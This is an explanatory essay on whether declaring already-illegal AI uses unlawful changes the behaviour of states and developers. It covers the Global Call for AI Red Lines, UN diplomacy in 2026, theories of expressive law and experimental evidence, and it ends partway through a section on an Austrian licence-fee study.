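# Do declaratory prohibitions on already-illegal AI uses change what states and developers do?

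## What a declaratory prohibition is and which AI uses are already illegal

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, announced that robocalls using AI-cloned voices are illegal unless the person called has agreed to receive them. The FCC interpreted the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 to include voices generated by software, rather than making a new rule.

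A declaratory prohibition is a statement that the law forbids some conduct, made when existing law already forbids it. Lawyers call a statement "declaratory" when it reports the law rather than making or changing it. Regulators issue declaratory prohibitions as rulings and guidance, legislatures write them into statutes, and states put them into treaties and joint declarations. Campaigners and UN officials now ask for many such statements about AI, including on weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers and chatbots that pass for people. The obvious doubt is whether these statements change what governments and companies do, since the conduct was already illegal and the penalty stays the same.

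### Restatement, clarification and extension

People use the phrase "already illegal" for three legally distinct kinds of statement. A restatement repeats a settled rule, a clarification settles whether an old rule covers a doubtful case, and an extension forbids something that was lawful. A rough way to sort them is to ask what competent lawyers would have said about the conduct the day before the statement. If they would have agreed that it was illegal, the statement is a restatement. If they would have disagreed with each other, it is a clarification. If they would have agreed that it was lawful, it is an extension.

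By this test, the FCC's ruling is a clarification. Congress had recorded messages in mind in 1991, and a caller could have argued that software that listens and replies is more like a live agent than a recording. US administrative law allows an agency to issue a declaratory order to "remove uncertainty" in such cases. The ruling would have been a restatement if it had only announced that defrauding people by telephone is a crime, and an extension if it had banned cloned voices even in calls that people have agreed to receive.

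Anyone measuring a prohibition's effects needs to know whether it clarifies, extends or restates existing law. A clarification can work through ordinary penalties, because a company that raises its estimate of losing in court from one in ten to nine in ten has a financial reason to stop. An extension creates a new duty. A restatement gives a well-informed company neither of these reasons to change, so any change that follows must have some other cause. The success of a new ban is therefore poor evidence that repeating an existing one would work.

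People who argue about AI rules have reasons to blur the distinction between new bans and restatements of existing law. Campaigners can present a new ban as existing law to avoid asking anyone for concessions, and governments that oppose the ban can describe it the same way to argue that it is redundant.

### Eight proposed prohibitions

The table classifies eight AI prohibitions that governments or campaigners have proposed. Several fall into more than one class, depending on the country, the wording or who the rule would bind.

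| Proposed prohibition | Main existing law | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that attack indiscriminately | Ban on indiscriminate attacks in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and in customary law | Restatement |
| AI help in making biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) and the national criminal laws that carry it out | Restatement for a person who seeks the weapon; extension for a developer whose model could help |
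| AI-made child abuse images | Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994; US federal laws on child pornography and obscenity | Restatement in Britain; partly a clarification in the United States |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | General fraud law, such as the US wire fraud statute and Britain's Fraud Act 2006 | Restatement |
| Discriminatory hiring tools | Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964; EU equal treatment directives | Restatement for the employer; clarification for the company that sells the tool |
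| Mass surveillance | Right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) and regional treaties | Clarification on a strict reading; extension on a looser one |
| AI systems that pass as human | Disclosure duty in the EU's AI Act; California's law on bots in sales and elections; general law on deceiving consumers | Restatement in the EU; extension in most other places |
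| Uncontrolled self-replication | None aimed at it; computer misuse laws cover break-ins to other people's machines | Extension |

Fraud is the cleanest case. The offence consists of deceiving someone for gain, and the instrument makes no difference to it.

Whether an AI use is already illegal can depend on the country, as child abuse images show. In 1994 the British parliament extended the 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, so a British minister who declares AI-made abuse images illegal is restating settled law. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual images that involve no real child, on free speech grounds, and Congress replaced it the next year with a narrower law aimed at obscene material. American law clearly covers images of an identifiable child, but prosecutors have to prove more when the image shows nobody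 who exists.

The disagreement over mass surveillance is about how to read a rule that nearly every state has accepted. Global Partners Digital (2026), a London organisation that works on human rights online, argues that states and companies must already respect privacy and keep any restriction of it lawful, necessary and proportionate. On that view, a red line against biometric mass surveillance spells out what the law already requires. But "proportionate" is open to interpretation. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception of communications can be lawful with enough safeguards, though it found Britain's former system in breach. A flat ban would therefore go further than the court did.

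The answer in the biological weapons row depends on whom the rule binds. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen for use as a weapon commits a crime in any state that has implemented the convention. The company that trained the chatbot generally does not, unless it knew and meant to help. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, separates red lines on uses, which limit the people who deploy and operate AI, from red lines on behaviours, which limit what a system can do even when a user instructs it. Under a red line on behaviours, a developer would have to show before release that its system refuses every request for help with biological weapons. The essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot show this. Existing law mostly addresses human acts, so it covers many of the proposed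 uses and few of the proposed behaviours. A rule that a system must be incapable of something usually extends existing law, even if the act has been a crime for decades.

Wording can also determine whether a proposal restates existing law or adds to it. A ban on autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants restates the law of war, while a ban on all autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" adds a condition that no general treaty contains. This difference recurs in the debate in Geneva over the draft text on such weapons.

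### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known request for AI prohibitions, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, mixes these classes. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories and more than 50 organisations. By mid-2026 it had over 300 prominent signatories, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers, and over 90 organisations.

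The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers want any later treaty to contain a list of prohibitions, a way to verify that states and companies comply, and an independent body to oversee it. Such a treaty would go well beyond a declaration, but the steps they proposed for 2026 were declaratory. States would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would summarise an agreed set in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would welcome that set or a group of ministers would open treaty negotiations.

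The campaign endorses no particular red line, but it offers ten examples, six on uses and four on behaviours. Existing law covers only a few of them well. Generating child abuse material is a crime in most countries, subject to the American doubt above. One example repeats the biological and chemical weapons conventions by forbidding the deployment of AI systems that violate them, but it also covers any system that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. In the EU, the AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, address undisclosed impersonation of humans. Criminal law covers people who carry out cyberattacks, while the Call's example concerns the "uncontrolled release" of an AI agent able to attack. The examples on self-replication and on systems that nobody can shut down have no counterpart in binding international law.

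Some precedents the campaign cites are weaker than they look. It supports the line against mass surveillance and social scoring by pointing out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted it, but they did so in a 2021 recommendation that is not legally binding, and the United States was not then a member. The line against letting AI make nuclear launch decisions rests on a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, which is an important political commitment but places no legal duty on either country.

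Governments have answered with statements on oversight and testing. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres made red lines one of four priorities at the UN Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Under that heading he named duties close to existing human rights law, such as protecting dignity and keeping humans answerable for decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. Separately, he asked for a legal ban on weapons that kill without human control. The co-chairs' summary, which the UN's technology office published as *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, does not include prohibitions among its four areas of emerging agreement: the promise of AI weighed against its risks, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights with special attention to children, and the need for cooperation. The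 consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, may partly explain this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They wrote that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law", which restates existing law, and they named no use that this law forbids. Their requests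 concern testing before release, common standards, and a possible international institution. Neither the United States nor China signed. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

On 24 September, the campaign's organisers and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which recalled the end-of-2026 request and welcomed the leaders' text. Its main demand was now a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, together with immediate negotiations on thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. Existing law does not limit recursive self-improvement as such, so this demand would extend the law.

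On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), committing to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The end of that year would fall almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The next UN Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement its signatories wanted.

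### What would count as success

A declaratory prohibition works if states or developers behave differently than they would have without it. Even a signed agreement would not settle whether it works. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the prohibition, so they have to estimate it from similar states or firms that it did not reach, or from the trend before it. The best method is an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the statement.

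A state complies with a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, but the rule is effective only if it caused that behaviour. A landlocked country without ships that joins a treaty against dumping waste at sea complies from the first day, though the treaty has no effect on it. If many members are like this, members will dump less than non-members, and a careless analyst will credit the treaty with a difference that geography caused. This is called a selection effect, because those who accepted the rule were already restrained.

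One of the campaign's own precedents has this problem. Its organisers credit the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 with establishing "a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning. But Britain had made it a crime in 2001, and other countries also had their own laws by 2005. The absence of cloned children since then is compliance, but we can't tell from that alone how much of it the declaration caused.

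The same caution applies to AI companies. The organisers note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal safety frameworks with something like red lines, so if these companies sign a declaration and keep to it, they may only be doing what they had planned. There would be better evidence of an effect if a company changed its plans, for example by withdrawing a feature or delaying a model that it would otherwise have released.

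For states, the difficulty is that the countries with the most AI computing power could stay out of a prohibition. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Without those two countries, a prohibition would leave out about 90% of that capacity, even if every other country accepted and kept it.

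The effects of some prohibitions will be hard to measure. No government is known to have handed the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to an AI system, so a ban cannot visibly reduce the number of cases. For such uses, analysts have to look for earlier signs, such as officials citing the rule when they review a design or engineers removing a function because of it.

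## How restating a rule could change behaviour when the penalty stays the same

Restating a rule adds no fines or inspectors, so any change in behaviour it causes must come from what people believe about the law, about each other, or about how a breach would look. Legal scholars call this an expressive effect because it comes from the content of a law rather than its penalties. They have proposed several mechanisms for it since the 1990s, and whether a restatement is worth issuing depends on which of them is at work.

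### A simple model

The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company is deciding whether to use AI in a way that may be unlawful. It abstains when

q(pF + R) > b

In this formula, b is the company's gain from the use, and q is the probability the company assigns to the use being unlawful. The chance that an authority punishes an unlawful use is p, and F is the penalty. R is the standing the company loses with customers, staff and governments by breaking the law, even if nobody punishes it.

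Suppose a company would gain 10 from a use of AI. If the use is unlawful, the company loses 8 in standing and has a one in ten chance of a penalty of 50, for an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 + 8 = 13. If the company puts the probability that the use is unlawful at 0.6, its expected cost is 7.8, and it goes ahead. If a regulator's statement raises that probability to 0.95, the expected cost becomes 12.35, and the company stops. The company changes its decision when the probability passes 10/13, or about 0.77. Even a large increase, from 0.3 to 0.7, would not change its conduct, because 0.7 is still below that threshold.

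Suppose a scammer who clones voices to rob pensioners has a one in a hundred chance of being sanctioned and no standing to lose, so R is 0. With the same gain and penalty, the expected cost is 0.5 even when the scammer is certain that the scheme is a crime, so no value of q is a deterrent. To deter the scammer, the police would have to raise the chance of punishment above one in five, or legislators would have to multiply the penalty by more than twenty.

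A restatement therefore has the least effect where illegality was never in doubt. For a company that already puts q at 0.99, complete certainty adds only 0.13 to the expected cost. Competent lawyers agree about a settled rule, so restating it can raise q much only among people who have not asked a lawyer. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices had more room to raise q because it clarified the law.

A declaration could still change the other terms. Officials who publicly condemn a use may feel obliged to prosecute it, which raises p. The loss of standing, R, rises if customers or other governments come to think worse of the use. Suppose a company knows that a use is unlawful, would gain 11 from it, and faces a loss of standing that has fallen to 5. Its total expected loss is then 10, so it goes ahead. If a declaration pushes the loss of standing above 6, the company stops, though it has learned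 nothing about the law. The gain, b, can also fall, because what a company gains by breaking a rule often depends on how many of its rivals break it. Most expressive theories are about changes in R and b.

### Social meaning and norms

In a 1996 article, *On the Expressive Function of Law*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that lawmakers often pass a law to make a statement, and that the statement can change social norms. Lighting a cigarette in a restaurant may look sociable in one decade and rude in the next, so the smoker faces more disapproval for the same act. Sunstein also insisted that supporters of such a law should judge it by its consequences and not be content that it expresses the right attitude. On this account, a prohibition should matter most when other people can see the conduct and those engaging in it care what others think.

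Restating a law can help even someone who already knows it, by changing how a refusal looks to others. Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, recalls the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument about duelling. A man who wanted to refuse a duel could cite the law against it without looking like a coward, since obeying the law was an acceptable excuse. An engineer whose manager asks for an unlawful feature is in a similar position. She may have known for years that the feature was illegal, but a recent public declaration makes it easier for her to object.

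In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter (1998) worked out when an unenforced law could produce a lasting shift in behaviour. He started from the premise that the rewards for keeping or breaking a norm depend on how many other people break it. Sometimes wrongdoing becomes less attractive as it spreads, as when dishonest sellers compete for the few buyers who have not moved to honest ones. The market then settles at one stable mix of honest and dishonest sellers. In such a market, an unenforced law brings modest benefits at best, and only if people respect the law enough to start punishing offenders themselves.

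In other settings wrongdoing becomes safer as it spreads. For example, asking a smoker to stop is riskier in a room full of smokers. Such a system has two stable states, one in which nearly everyone complies and one in which nearly everyone offends, and a law can tip it from one to the other. The share of people who must switch before others follow varies a lot. In one of Cooter's examples it is at least 76%. In another it is 31%, after which the system moves by itself to a state where only a quarter do wrong. He suggests that American airport smoking bans and laws requiring dog owners to clean up worked this way, with rude remarks from bystanders taking the place of fines.

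By Cooter's reasoning, a declaration on AI will have either a large effect or almost none. Suppose most sellers of voice-cloning software demand proof that the speaker has consented. A seller that doesn't ask stands out, and payment firms and app stores can drop it without losing much business. If hardly any sellers ask, one that does loses customers. A declaration could move the market from few sellers asking to most asking if enough of them changed together, but nobody knows how many that would take.

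### Law as information about attitudes

Richard McAdams, an American law professor, has argued that people learn from a law what other people approve of. Nadler's review of this literature, *Expressive law and social norms*, explains that elected legislators have good reason to know what their constituents think, so a new statute is evidence of majority opinion. This matters most when people have misjudged each other's views. In the American South in the mid-twentieth century, some white people privately doubted segregation but kept quiet because they thought nearly everyone else supported it. A law could correct that mistake if people believed it reflected broad opinion.

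The effect depends on how much people learn about others' views from the declaration. They learn nothing new about public attitudes from a declaration against AI-made child abuse images. They might learn a good deal if eighty governments whose views had been unclear declared some military use of AI unlawful. Disagreement is also informative. When the United States and China did not join the leaders' text of September 2026, other governments learned how far support for it reached.

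### When an announcement can select an outcome

A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea, and *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) applied it to law. If a country has no custom about which side of the road to use, its government can create one by announcing "drive on the left". Each driver then keeps left because the others probably will, without needing to fear a fine or respect the government.

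Few disputes are as harmless as that, so McAdams turned to a game called Hawk/Dove, in which two people want different things but both lose if they fight. For example, a film studio might want to reuse an actor's cloned voice when the actor objects. If one side insists and the other yields, the side that insists gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they compromise and get 1 each. If both insist, the production stops and each loses 1.

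Each side does better by yielding if its opponent insists (0 rather than −1) and by insisting if its opponent yields (2 rather than 1). Without guidance, each side in equilibrium insists half the time, so they clash in one case out of four and each averages only 0.5.

Suppose an official body now announces that cloning a voice requires consent. The studio then expects the actor to insist, and it yields because yielding is better than a clash. It will do this as long as it thinks the actor is more likely than not to insist, even if it finds the announcement unfair. In McAdams's own version of the game, each side loses 2 in a clash, and the studio would yield if it put the chance of the actor insisting above one in three. The more both sides fear a clash, the weaker the announcement needed to settle the matter. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003)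 found in a laboratory version that messages highlighting one outcome tended to produce it.

In a prisoner's dilemma the same announcement fails. Swapping two of the payoffs is enough to turn one game into the other.

| First side | Second side | First side's payoff in Hawk/Dove | First side's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Yields | 2 | 2 |
| Yields | Yields | 1 | 1 |
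| Yields | Insists | 0 | −1 |
| Insists | Insists | −1 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, insisting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (2 against 1, and 0 against −1). If "insisting" means fielding a forbidden weapon, an announcement could persuade each of two rival states that the other will hold back, but each would still do better by fielding the weapon. McAdams accepts that cooperation problems of this kind may need sanctions.

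Some arms rivalries have different payoffs. Suppose a state fielding the weapon alone gains only 0.5, because allies are appalled or the weapon is unreliable. Mutual restraint, worth 1 to each state, is then the best outcome for both, and each will hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above two in three. A declaration can provide some of that confidence, and verification can provide more. Disagreements about whether a declaration could restrain military AI are often about which payoffs the states face.

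McAdams's example of medieval Iceland suits international law better than the traffic example. Iceland had courts but no police or sheriffs, so the winner of a case had to enforce the judgment with the help of relatives. Judgments still mattered because they helped the winner gather allies and gave the loser's friends a reason to stay out of the dispute. Both families also expected the winner to press the claim. A state that is attacked may get similar help from an earlier declaration that the method of attack is unlawful.

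People can coordinate on an announcement only if it is well known and stands out. McAdams imagines a country choosing between three systems of measurement, each with many supporters. In that case, one more endorsement changes nothing unless something sets it apart from the rest. AI policy also has many announcements, with three joint texts on advanced AI between late September and early November 2026 alone. A General Assembly resolution or a court ruling would stand out more than another joint statement.

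### States that want esteem

States that sign human rights treaties get little in return from the other members, so material interest does not easily explain why they comply. Geisinger and Stein (2007) argue in *A Theory of Expressive International Law* that states want the esteem of the states they trade and cooperate with. In their model, a government evaluates a policy by multiplying its certainty about each expected consequence by how good or bad it considers that consequence, then adding up the results.

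Their example is detention without trial, again with invented numbers. Each effect's score is its certainty, on a scale that runs to 100, multiplied by its value. A government is fairly sure that the policy protects against terrorism (50 × 50 = 2,500) and that it restricts liberty (40 × −40 = −1,600). Without outside pressure the total is +900, so it would detain. Now add disapproval from other states, which the government values at −10. If its certainty of disapproval is 30, the total is still +600. At 95 the total drops to −50, and the government gives up the policy. A new democracy anxious for acceptance might value disapproval at −50, and a certainty of 30 would then be enough to bring the total to −600.

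A declaration can make a government more certain that others disapprove. It does little to make the government care, since on this theory the wish for esteem comes from trade and other cooperation. Geisinger and Stein expect universal ratification but little compliance when a treaty sets weak duties and nobody monitors them, because a state loses no esteem for a breach that nobody sees. They also warn of "rebel" states, which win admiration from other outsiders by breaking the norm. For such a state R is negative, so stronger condemnation makes a breach more attractive.

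Both authors acknowledge that a state is not a person. The diplomats who sign a declaration on military AI may want esteem abroad, while the officials who buy the weapons answer to a different minister and may never read the declaration.

### Whether states and AI companies meet the conditions

Roy argues that a law has an expressive effect only if people know it better than they know what those around them do. People who can watch their colleagues do not need a statute to learn what is acceptable. Surveys suggest that this condition is often not met. Two years after Germany adopted a comprehensive policy on workplace harassment, fewer than half of people knew of it. British employees who said they knew the law on harassment filled in its details from their own beliefs and what they saw at work. People in that position guess the law from custom, but the theories depend on people learning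 what is customary from the law.

States generally know the rules, because foreign and defence ministries employ legal advisers. A government that knows a rule learns nothing from hearing it again, so any effect on states would come mainly through esteem and coordination. AI companies vary more in how well they know the law. The largest have legal departments, though engineers and product managers choose many of the features. A five-person firm building on another company's model may have no lawyer and could learn of a rule from a regulator's notice. Surveys of the general public do not show how many firms are in that position.

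The theories also require a speaker who credibly represents people whose opinion the audience values. Nadler gives the example of American gun owners, many of whom see regulation as an attack on their way of life, so gun sales rise when new limits seem likely. The General Assembly may speak credibly for most governments, but its disapproval is unlikely to influence the Trump administration much. Companies care about the opinions of their customers, investors, rivals and potential hires. A regulator with a record of bringing cases is likely to get more of their attention than a UN resolution.

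Companies also judge a new rule by whether earlier ones were enforced. Roy cites a study of 19 South American countries that strengthened their patent and copyright laws. Foreign companies were quicker than local ones to file for patents, and the researchers hypothesised that local companies wanted proof that the new laws would work. If that is right, companies will give a declaration the least weight in countries that did not enforce their earlier technology rules.

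The conditions can be easier to meet early on. Roy notes that French people took the first pandemic lockdown as a guide to proper behaviour, but that resistance had grown by the second set of restrictions a few months later, when people had formed their own expectations. A declaration on a new AI use might likewise have more effect before an industry has settled its habits. Lawyers are also most likely to disagree at that stage about whether existing law covers the use, so some of the effect would come from clarifying the law.

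### Three ways a restatement can backfire

Lawyers worry that a list of forbidden acts will be read as permitting whatever it leaves out, which is called an a contrario inference. Suppose a declaration bans government systems that score citizens on their social behaviour but does not mention tenant scoring. A company selling tenant scores can argue that the drafters considered scoring and chose to ban only that kind. In the model above, if the company's estimate of the probability that its product is unlawful falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its expected cost falls from 10.4 to 9.1. This is less than the gain of 10, so a company that had abstained now goes ahead.

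Drafters can answer this objection with a saving clause, which preserves all the law outside the list. The best known is the Martens clause, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899, which keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience in cases that the treaty does not cover. The EU's AI Act has a plainer version, under which its list of banned practices does not affect other prohibitions in EU law. Such a clause is a good answer in court, but it does less for a product manager who remembers the list and has never read the clause, because, as McAdams observes, what an announcement mentions stands out more than what it omits.

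A list can also describe forbidden conduct more narrowly than the general rule does. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. If a declaration condemned only "fully autonomous" weapons that attack indiscriminately, a government could argue that its own system is not fully autonomous because an officer switches it on. The usual example of this problem is the 1899 declaration against projectiles that spread poison gas, which did not mention gas released from cylinders. Lawyers also sometimes argue that a specific rule displaces a general one on the same subject, in which case the general rule would no longer prohibit what the specific rule leaves out.

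Drafters can avoid leaving gaps by stating the general rule first, offering the list as examples of it, and defining each example by its effect rather than its mechanism. However, open wording is harder to coordinate on. The leaders' sentence that AI must follow international law has no gaps, but no engineer could tell from it which feature to remove. Drafters who want both full coverage and clear guidance can pair a broad rule with a few concrete cases that nobody disputes.

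A declaration may also substitute for enforcement. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway's 2002 statistics suggested that some states' human rights practices grew worse after they ratified treaties, though critics replied that ratification brings closer scrutiny and so more recorded abuses. Geisinger and Stein think that real backsliding is possible in narrow circumstances, because a government that had avoided torture partly to show its good character can now show it more easily by ratifying. They expect this only where a strong norm existed before the treaty and the government is sure that it will face no consequences for a breach. Restatements often meet the first condition, since they repeat rules that states have already accepted, so the danger depends largely on whether anyone monitors compliance.

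Unenforced laws may also weaken later ones. Roy compares South Korea and India. A 2015 South Korean law capping gifts to officials at 50,000 won (about $45) quickly cut lavish giving, while dowries remain common in India six decades after parliament banned them. She argues that Koreans expected each other to obey the law, whereas people in a society where most break some law feel little shame at breaking another. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that legislators who issue many unenforced prohibitions will find it harder to get people to obey the next one.

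Drafters can answer this objection by adding requirements that outsiders can check. Geisinger and Stein favoured a proposal for the UN disability convention under which each state would draw up its own baseline and action plan with its agencies and disabled people's organisations, so that it could not later call its targets unrealistic. A declaration on discriminatory hiring software could likewise name the agency responsible and require it to publish the number of cases it opens each year. The objection also assumes that regulators would otherwise have enforced the law, so opponents who rely on it should be able to name the inspections or prosecutions that a declaration would replace.

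## Experiments on laws and reminders with little or no enforcement

To measure an expressive effect, a researcher needs a law whose message changes while its penalty stays close to zero. Swiss compulsory voting laws are an example. Five cantons used to fine citizens who did not vote, usually less than a dollar, and some added the fine to the tax bill. Four of the five abolished the duty to vote at different times. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999.

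When a canton dropped its legal duty to vote, which carried a fine of about a dollar, turnout fell by an average of six to ten percentage points beyond a nationwide decline. Few people would vote just to avoid so small a fine. To check whether voters were unusually sensitive to small burdens, Funk also looked at cantons that introduced postal voting. This spared people far more trouble than the fine had caused them, yet turnout did not rise significantly. She concluded that the old law had raised turnout mainly by making clear that voting was a duty.

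Four changes in the law are a small sample, and the results varied widely. Turnout fell by between 5 and nearly 20 percent in Aargau, St. Gallen and Thurgau, but Funk found no significant effect in Zurich, where turnout had already been falling faster than elsewhere. Legislators there may have dropped a duty to vote that people had already stopped observing. The cantons also withdrew a rule rather than restating one, and people may be more likely to notice a repeal.

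Funk did not count the eight cantons that called voting a duty but had no fine, partly because citizens there might have forgotten the duty. If they had, the tiny fine elsewhere may have mattered as a regular reminder that the law existed.

### Announcements in laboratory games

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the payoffs fixed and change only the announcement. McAdams and Nadler used Hawk/Dove, a game in which each side wants its own way but both lose from a clash. Before choosing, the players received a message pointing to one of the outcomes, which was picked by a visibly random device in some sessions and delivered by another participant in others. Both kinds of message made the highlighted outcome more common, although neither changed the payoffs. The participant had significantly more influence than the device only when the researchers had chosen them on merit.

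That result is encouraging for official statements because it suggests people can coordinate on a message with no authority behind it. A body that has earned its position should do somewhat better than a random device. However, the players in this game already had a reason to avoid a clash.

Cooter's theory of tipping points predicts large effects in some settings and small ones in others. He and the economist Iris Bohnet tested this prediction in *Expressive Law* (2003). They simulated a law in three different games by attaching a penalty to one of the choices, which players would pay only with some probability. Announcing the penalty made players jump to the outcome that was better for everyone in a coordination game, but it had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma or in a "crowding" game, where a choice pays less as more people make it.

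These results fit McAdams's view that an announcement can solve a coordination problem but not a prisoner's dilemma. These experiments are hard to apply to governments and companies because they do not publish their payoffs and have reasons to misdescribe them.

### Obeying a rule that nobody enforces

Some people follow rules even when they have nothing to coordinate. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reported experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online. In the main task, each person moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. The instructions stated the rule to wait until the light turned green. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second, so waiting cost them money. They acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light harmed nobody.

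Of 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70% waited. Of another 2,762 who first answered questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited. People who followed the rule gave up about half of what they could have earned. Nearly 80% of onlookers asked to judge the task thought most people would find waiting very appropriate, so even this pointless rule came with social expectations. In a further experiment, participants who saw others break the rule were moderately more likely to break it themselves.

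This is good evidence that a rule alone can change what people do, since they had no other reason to wait. It is weaker evidence that restating a rule does so. People who obey rules for their own sake should already be obeying the existing law, so a restatement can reach them only if they had not heard of the law or had forgotten it. The 30 to 42% who jumped the light also matter, because some rules need much higher compliance than others. A rule that 60% of employers follow could prevent a great deal of discriminatory hiring, but 60% compliance with a rule against AI help with biological weapons would be disastrous.

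Rules also affect how much people find out before they act. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) asked 784 Americans to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser 60 cents and option B 50. A stranger would receive 10 cents from one option and 50 from the other, and the chooser could look up which was which before deciding. Some could look for free, and others had to pay one cent.

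With no instructions, 32% of choosers looked. A request on the screen to pick A lowered that share to 25%, and so did a request to pick B, even though picking B meant giving up money. Among those who did not look, 86% chose A without a request, and the request to pick B cut that share by 51 percentage points.

Hoeft and colleagues tested the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a rule replaces a person's own weighing of reasons. If he is right, a clear prohibition saves an engineer from working out the harms of a feature from scratch. It could also discourage the engineer from asking about the harms of a feature not on the list, which would make the a contrario problem worse. But the evidence is thin. The fall from 32% to 25% was barely statistically significant, the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and the requests came from experimenters and concerned a few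 cents.

### Legal thresholds and disapproval

Laws could also work by changing what people think others disapprove of. This is hard to study because legislators often ban things that people already dislike. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) avoids this problem by studying laws with exact numerical limits. Selling alcohol to someone aged 17 years and 11 months does about as much harm as selling it to someone aged 18 years and 1 month. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the likely cause.

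The researchers described such cases to 1,248 people in Britain and scored their answers from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Most participants could earn a bonus by matching other people's answers, which gave them a reason to report the general view rather than their own. The table shows how much approval dropped at the legal threshold, as a range across the samples.

| Conduct | Legal side and illegal side compared | Drop in approval |
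|---|---|---|
| Sex with a younger person | One month above or below the age of consent | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol | Buyer one month above or below 18 | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Carrying undeclared cash into the country | 100 euros below or above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | Blood alcohol of 0.079% or 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 69 or 71 miles per hour | 0.27 to 0.78 |

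To test whether participants were using legality as an easy way to match each other, the researchers paid some of them to guess opinions that an earlier group had already given. This removed the need to coordinate, but the drops remained. Arbitrary thresholds with no legal meaning did not produce similar drops. The pattern also appeared in China.

These findings support the claim that law shapes disapproval, but penalties may be part of the reason. Lane and colleagues propose that people think less of an offender partly because he was willing to risk punishment and a criminal record for a small gain. They expect weaker effects where authorities tolerate breaches or people often break the law by accident, which may explain the driving results. The study measured judgments of other people's conduct, so it cannot show how many shopkeepers turned a customer away.

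Feldman and Nadler (2005), in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, found a similar dependence on sanctions in attitudes to unauthorised copying of music and other files. Formal and informal sanctions both affected how acceptable people thought file sharing was. Copyright law presented without sanctions had no such effect, and neither did reminders of why copying was wrong.

A prohibition in the form "no system may do X above threshold Y" could create the kind of line Lane and colleagues studied, but few proposed AI prohibitions have such a threshold. A requirement that surveillance be "proportionate", for example, has no clear cutoff like an eighteenth birthday, so people who want to condemn a particular system must first agree that it is disproportionate.

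### Letters about an existing duty

Reminding people of a duty they already have comes closest to restating a law. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2009) describes a large test in Austria. Households with a television or radio had to pay a yearly licence fee, which was between €206 and €263 in 2005 for those with a television. The agency that collected it gave the researchers the addresses of 50,498 people who appeared not to have registered. A random 5% received no letter, and the rest received one of six versions.

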